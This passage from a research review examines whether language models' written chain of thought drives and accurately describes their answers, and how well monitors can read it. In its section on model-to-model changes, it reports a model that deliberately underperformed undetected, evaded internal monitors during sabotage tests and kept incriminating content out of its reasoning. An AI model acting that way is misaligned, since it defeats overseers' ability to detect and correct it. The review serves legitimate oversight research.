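Gemma 2 9B's low rate on GSM8K may therefore have more to do with how easy the errors were to notice. A changed number of apples conflicts directly with a number in the question, whereas the model has to redo the swap to notice a changed arrangement of boxes. Xin's fixed format also leaves no obvious place to write "Wait". Xin also discusses a study of 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy when their mathematical reasoning contained planted errors. Larger models could well be better at detecting such errors and still use their own correct steps.

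The rule that harder tasks make the text matter more doesn't hold for weak models. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's study, for example, patching a step changed Qwen3-1.7B's answer less often on longer chains, probably because the model made more mistakes in the remaining steps. The measured influence of a step probably rises with difficulty until the model begins to fail even when it writes out its reasoning, and then falls. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* could show only the rise, because it kept only problems that the model had solved. The tasks in Lanham and colleagues' study may have been too hard for the smallest models to benefit much from reasoning.

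### Does reasoning training matter more than size?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue that training predicts reliance better than size does. In March 2026 they published tests of 16 large models, including several closed ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from the model's written steps and counted how often the answer changed:

| Model | Answer changed, school mathematics (%) | Answer changed, film reviews (%) |
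|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 91.3 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Small models (0.8B to 8B), average | 55 | 8 |

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Model size doesn't explain them, since DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and the R1 model has 32 billion. Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 both use 10 billion parameters for each token, but deleting a sentence from the reasoning about a film review changed 0% of Qwen's answers and 37% of MiniMax's.

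The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. The film-review task has only two answers, positive and negative, so random guessing would match the original answer about half the time. But when Basu and Chakraborty gave o4-mini just one of its own sentences, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time. Reordering the sentences changed 91% of its answers. Most likely, o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the altered prompts, and the test counted this as a change.

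Low figures are ambiguous too. Written steps raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on school mathematics from 2% to 96%, but deleting any one sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. As with other deletion tests, the remaining sentences may contain enough for the model to reach the same answer.

The division by training is also partly circular. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hasn't said whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified the model by its behaviour, which is what the training was supposed to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably used reinforcement learning on reasoning for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the study classes as general-purpose models.

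Other evidence on the effect of training is mixed. On problems where the earlier steps were correct, Xin found a difference of at most 3 percentage points between the base and chat versions of Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. This comparison holds size and architecture fixed, but it provides little evidence about long reasoning because the thinking mode was off.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed planted errors in 5.1% of cases on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. It followed them less often than Llama on all three benchmarks, and less often than Gemma on the two harder ones, though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. The study suggests that reasoning training teaches models to check their work. But the researchers edited steps that the model wrote after its thinking section,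 when it may already have had the answer. Reasoning training may well change how models use their written reasoning, but these experiments don't show by how much or in which direction.

### The gap at the frontier

The tests with the clearest controls used small models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and its researchers say they lacked the computing power to test models of 70 billion or more. Xin tested models of up to 14 billion. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, but it dates from 2023.

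Basu and Chakraborty's study is the only one of these that includes frontier models from 2026, and its main measure can't reliably distinguish a changed answer from a missing one. Many providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so outside researchers can't replace a step in the full trace and let the model continue.

So no one has shown where the boundary lies for the largest models. A frontier model may manage many more swaps internally than Xin's models did. A simple first step would be to measure its accuracy without written steps. The model would have to answer immediately, because a hidden reasoning trace would let it write the steps anyway.

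## Deciding what the results say about reasoning as self-description

A reader can treat a chain of thought as a workspace, which is good if it helps the model compute the answer, or as a report, which is good if it accurately describes how the model got there. The same line can succeed as a workspace and fail as a report. For example, "3 x 8 = 24" does so if the user suggested 19 as the answer and the model worked backward from 19 to get the 24.

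Levy and colleagues use "reasoning tokens" for the sequence that the model works with and "reasoning text" for the same sequence as a person reads it. They treat the tokens as a state, which only has to hold what the next pass needs, rather than a log, which has to match what already happened. Many different computations could leave the same state behind. Their Catalan program, for instance, could compute two terms at a time and write only the second. It would write 1, 5 and 42, recompute the missing terms whenever it needed them, and still get the final term right.

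They also give a reason to expect a gap between the two roles. When developers reward only the final answer, the reasoning tokens only have to help produce that answer, and a true account of the calculation gets no extra reward. However, models first learn from human writing, in which "24" nearly always means 24, so it is sensible to assume by default that the tokens have their ordinary meanings.

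### Text that helps and describes nothing

If the written steps help only because of their content, replacing them with dots should remove the benefit. It did in the early experiments by Wei and by Lanham. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that transformers can nevertheless learn to use dots. They trained a small transformer (34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM. Each problem is a list of short digit strings, and the model decides whether any three add up to zero in every position, modulo 10 (so 4 + 3 + 3 counts as 0).

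With twelve strings, a model that had to answer immediately got 66% right, close to guessing, while a model with dots before its answer got 100%. Each dot gives the network a place to add up one pair of strings, and a later layer can look for a third string that completes the sum. None of these pair sums depends on another, so the network can compute them all in parallel.

Pfau and colleagues had trouble teaching models to use dots. Models trained only on dots did no better than models without dots. The successful models also trained on written solutions that listed the pair sums in a parallel layout. Written solutions in which each step depended on the previous one almost never taught a model to use dots.

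Some large models now benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the word "Answer:". They included five worked examples that contained filler too. Accuracy rose as follows:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 (%) | Kimi K2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 to 24 | 27 to 36 |
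| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 to 70 | 69 to 75 |
| Equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 to 61 | 18 to 36 |

In the last example, a model has to work out values such as 81 for da to reach 164, and the dots show none of them. Using a logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found such values in the activations at the dots. They then replaced the stored activations there with those from a matched problem with a different middle value. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking of next tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it gave the other problem's answer in only 6%. The dots therefore carried information that affected the answer, but the swap damaged the calculation more often than it redirected it.

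Filler can improve a model's answers without any hidden reasoning about the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but these depended heavily on the filler and the task. For Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the fillers that did the most harm without worked examples helped the most when the prompt included five or ten examples. In one multiplication test, filler still helped even when the researchers blocked it from attending to the question. The model could not have been using the filler to work on the problem, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a change in how the model spread its attention.

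These results rule out the argument that reasoning must describe the model's calculation because it improves accuracy. They do not show that ordinary reasoning works the same way as filler. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the activations in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, as one would expect if the model works out each value when it gets to it. This is weak evidence, because the activations just before a number have to contain it however the model arrived at it.

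### Used or unused, accurate or inaccurate

Use and accuracy can combine in four ways. Earlier results supply a reasonable case for three of them:

| | Accurate account | Inaccurate or incomplete account |
|---|---|---|
| **Used** | Qwen3 14B tracks boxes through swaps and continues from whatever arrangement is on the page | Hinted reasoning never mentions the hint, yet still pushes the model to the wrong option in a prompt without it |
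| **Unused** | No clear case | A small model writes about canned peas and correctly answers a question about shark bones |

The reasoning about the boxes is the best example of text that works in both roles. Qwen3 14B's responses to Xin's edits show that the text names the right inputs and the right operation. It makes no claim about how the network carries out a swap.

In the hinted case, Macar and colleagues showed that the model used its written reasoning, which is incomplete rather than false. In the cosine problem, the written account is false, but nobody has shown whether the final 4 came from the written 0.8. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites the cosine problem as evidence that the written steps had little effect on the answer, a stronger claim than Lindsey and colleagues' graph supports.

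To fill the empty cell, researchers would need to show that changing a step has no effect on the answer and that the model really did the calculation stated in that step. For the square root of 0.64, the graph confirmed the calculation, but nobody tested whether the answer depended on the written result. Models can often do without the checks they write after an answer has settled, but nobody has traced whether a check such as "19 + 5 = 24" reflects an addition inside the model.

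The example with the peas comes from a model that Puduppully and colleagues deliberately trained on irrelevant traces, so it shows that this can happen, but not that it is typical.

### Which sentences describe the model at all

Much of a chain of thought is about the problem rather than the model. "24 - 5 = 19" is a statement about numbers, and it is true whatever happens inside the model. A reader who sees it in a worked solution will still infer that the model subtracted 5 from 24, but that is a claim about the model and needs its own evidence.

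| Sentence | Subject | Is it a self-description? | Evidence that would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24 - 5 = 19" | The problem | No, though its position suggests one | A correct calculation with a different result |
| "Let me check this" | The process | Yes | No check follows, or the "check" approves any number |
| "I choose B because the passage mentions a pilgrimage" | The reason | Yes | The choice stays the same when the passage no longer mentions one |

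"Let me check this" announces something the model is about to do. If the next line goes straight to the answer, the model has not checked anything on the page. If a check does follow, a researcher can test whether it could have come out differently by planting a wrong number before the sentence and counting how often the model catches it. A model that confirms wrong numbers as readily as right ones is not really checking them. If the sentence announces an action outside the model, such as running a program, an execution log can show whether it happened.

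Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" may encode something other than real reflection. There is already some support for a simpler version of this idea, that a word can be useful in the workspace whether or not it is true as a report. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" to logic problems, it helped the model recover even though it did not express any doubt of the model's.

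Claims about reasons are the hardest to test because they usually imply more than they state. If a model writes "I choose B because the passage mentions a pilgrimage," it states that the mention influenced its choice and implies that it left out nothing more important. The pilgrimage may be an excellent reason to choose B without having influenced the model. Editing the passage tests that influence, but to test whether the model left out something more important, a researcher has to vary things it didn't mention, such as a professor's opinion or the order of the options.

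### What would make the text an explanation

Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for faithfulness in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The text must follow sound procedure, its steps must affect the answer, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. To test whether a step matters, they suggest replacing it with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant. Their best argument for causal checks is that reading the text can't show whether it is faithful, because a coherent explanation may be entirely invented and a flawed one may reflect what the model did. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct 13 without comment.

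"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. The paper doesn't call for people to stop using the text. It distinguishes causal text, whose steps affect the answer, from faithful text, which accurately describes how the model reached the answer, and regards causal text as a worthwhile partial goal.

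Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. They describe deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12, and they conclude that it had not relied on the step. But this shows only that the model can answer without the step, and it may have used the step when it was there. The mistake is a good argument for their position, because it shows how easily someone can misread even a causal test.

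On one view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by recalling similar cases and explain it from textbook knowledge, and a doctor could still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis. This seems right for the doctor, but an unfaithful explanation doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats men and women differently.

The case for reading the text is strongest on problems too long for one pass, because the model has to write down intermediate results and a person may be able to read them. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this works in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the reasoning behind correct answers to difficult benchmark questions from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage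 is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Five reasoning models scored 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum on legibility and 95% to 99% on coverage.

This is good evidence that the text usually contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues don't claim that the model followed those steps. They say that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They also chose benchmarks known to be hard instead of checking that each model needed written reasoning for each question, so some answers may not have required it.

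Levy and colleagues object to reading the tokens as thoughts at all. They argue that treating the tokens as a state explains the evidence with fewer assumptions. It accounts for why the tokens help, why people can often read them as steps, and why they may still misdescribe the computation. The architecture doesn't require the model to use a word as a person would. Levy and colleagues also cite Kambhampati and others who argue against treating the text as a faithful explanation.

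That is a good reason for caution, but "not a faithful explanation" is too strong as a general statement about reasoning text. In Xin's experiment, capable models given an edited arrangement reached the result that its ordinary meaning predicts. A private code could in principle produce the same behaviour, but that explanation would be needlessly complicated. The objection is more convincing for remarks such as "I need to reconsider", whose ordinary meaning predicts no particular result.

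### Necessary reasoning that leaves out a cause

A model's written reasoning can contain everything needed to solve a problem and still omit what an auditor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such cases in hard classification tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using details such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers sampled the model's reasoning at least a thousand times with a given detail in the prompt and again with the sentence containing it removed. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning.

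Let $p_{11}$ be the chance of a correct diagnosis with the detail and $p_{01}$ the chance without it, both with reasoning. Let $\pi_Z$ be the share of correct responses whose text uses the detail in its reasoning. Then

$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}, \qquad M_1 = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi_Z}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is the smallest share of correct responses that the detail could have influenced, and $M_1$ is the share of correct responses whose reasoning uses the detail, divided by $R$. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. If only 1% of the correct responses use the patient's sex in their reasoning, $M_1$ is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05.

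For the thyroid cases, $R$ averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone). $M_1$ was close to zero for both. Because models often copy out the whole patient record first, a language model judged whether each text used a detail or only repeated it. In another medical task, the model's reasoning also seldom mentioned the influence of age and sex.

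The patient's sex and the thyroxine field seem to have influenced the answer mostly while the model was writing, much like the hints in Macar and colleagues' study. To test whether the model instead needed its text for the diagnosis but added the effect of such details only at the end, the researchers took reasoning written without the detail and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer stopped changing. At that point, they inserted the detail into the prompt, kept the activations for the existing text fixed, and asked for an answer. For a subset of the thyroid cases, this produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

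The measure has limits, which Bürger and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A detail that changes the answer only in close cases may not deserve a mention, and they have to assume that any sizeable effect does deserve one. $R$ also applies to a collection of responses, so it can't identify which responses the detail influenced. Their claim that necessary reasoning cannot be a rationalisation is too strong, because a model may need the first half of its text to reach a diagnosis and use the second half to justify it.

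Their findings are compatible with Emmons and colleagues' high coverage scores, because a model can write a complete argument for a diagnosis without revealing that the patient's sex made it more likely to write that argument. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence will become visible if processing it takes enough consecutive passes, but they have not tested this.

### Reading a model that can control its text

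Monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

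These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are much weaker evidence of what Astra does in ordinary use than of what it can do. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were worried about Astra's looped layers, though not necessarily because the layers made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

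### Reporting each claim separately

"The reasoning is transparent" could mean several of these things at once. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that researchers report four properties separately:

- Visibility: can an observer see the reasoning, or only a summary?
- Mechanistic faithfulness: does the text reflect the computation behind the output?
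- Mechanistic localisability: can researchers find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour?
- Behavioural monitorability: can a particular monitor detect the behaviour better than a baseline can?

Two experiments illustrate the need for this. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Removing a direction linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the model used this information. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury matched human grades 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury's failure was not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

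In the other experiment, a false expert opinion swayed the same model's answers. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, but seven attempts to locate the mechanism failed. A monitor can therefore succeed without explaining how the model computes its answers.

Under the proposal, every claim comes with a "licensing statement" that names the property and the evidence, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The example is a university that wants to use the DeepSeek model as a tutor. The university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, and may treat the answers as based on the reasoning only if someone later tests this. It cannot show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

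The format would prevent a good deal of confusion, but its labels can hide differences. The monitor had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer also got 22 out of 22. The result supports using the monitor but doesn't show that the reasoning helped it. The label "unsupported" is also ambiguous. In the tutor example it covers inconclusive tests, but a hurried reader could think the reasoning had failed those tests.

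### Judging one stated step

Suppose a user asks about the 3 packs of 8 pens, adds "I make it 19", and gets the reply "3 x 8 = 24. 24 - 5 = 19." To judge the first step:

1. Separate what it states from what it suggests. It states a product. It suggests that the model got the 24 from the 3 and the 8, and then used it to reach 19.
2. Check the statement. The product is 24, so the step is correct as a claim about the problem.
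3. Ask for the answer without any written steps. If the model says 19, it can do without the 24 on this problem. It may still have used it, so continue.
4. Change the 24 to 26, delete everything after it, and let the model continue many times. An answer of 21 shows that it used the number. If it answers 19, read the continuation, because it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. With access to the activations, leave the text alone and patch in the 26 from a problem about 2 packs of 13 pens.
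5. Change where the 24 might have come from. With 4 packs, the model should write 32. With 3 packs and the suggestion "I make it 18", it should still write 24. If it writes 23, it has probably added the 5 pens back to the user's answer.
6. Claim only what the tests support, and give the number of runs.

If the answer becomes 21 in 19 of 20 runs, and the product stays at 24 whatever the user suggests, it is reasonable to conclude that the model used the 24 and probably did not take it from the user. The model may have calculated the product or retrieved it from memory, and the line "3 x 8 = 24" is an acceptable description of either.
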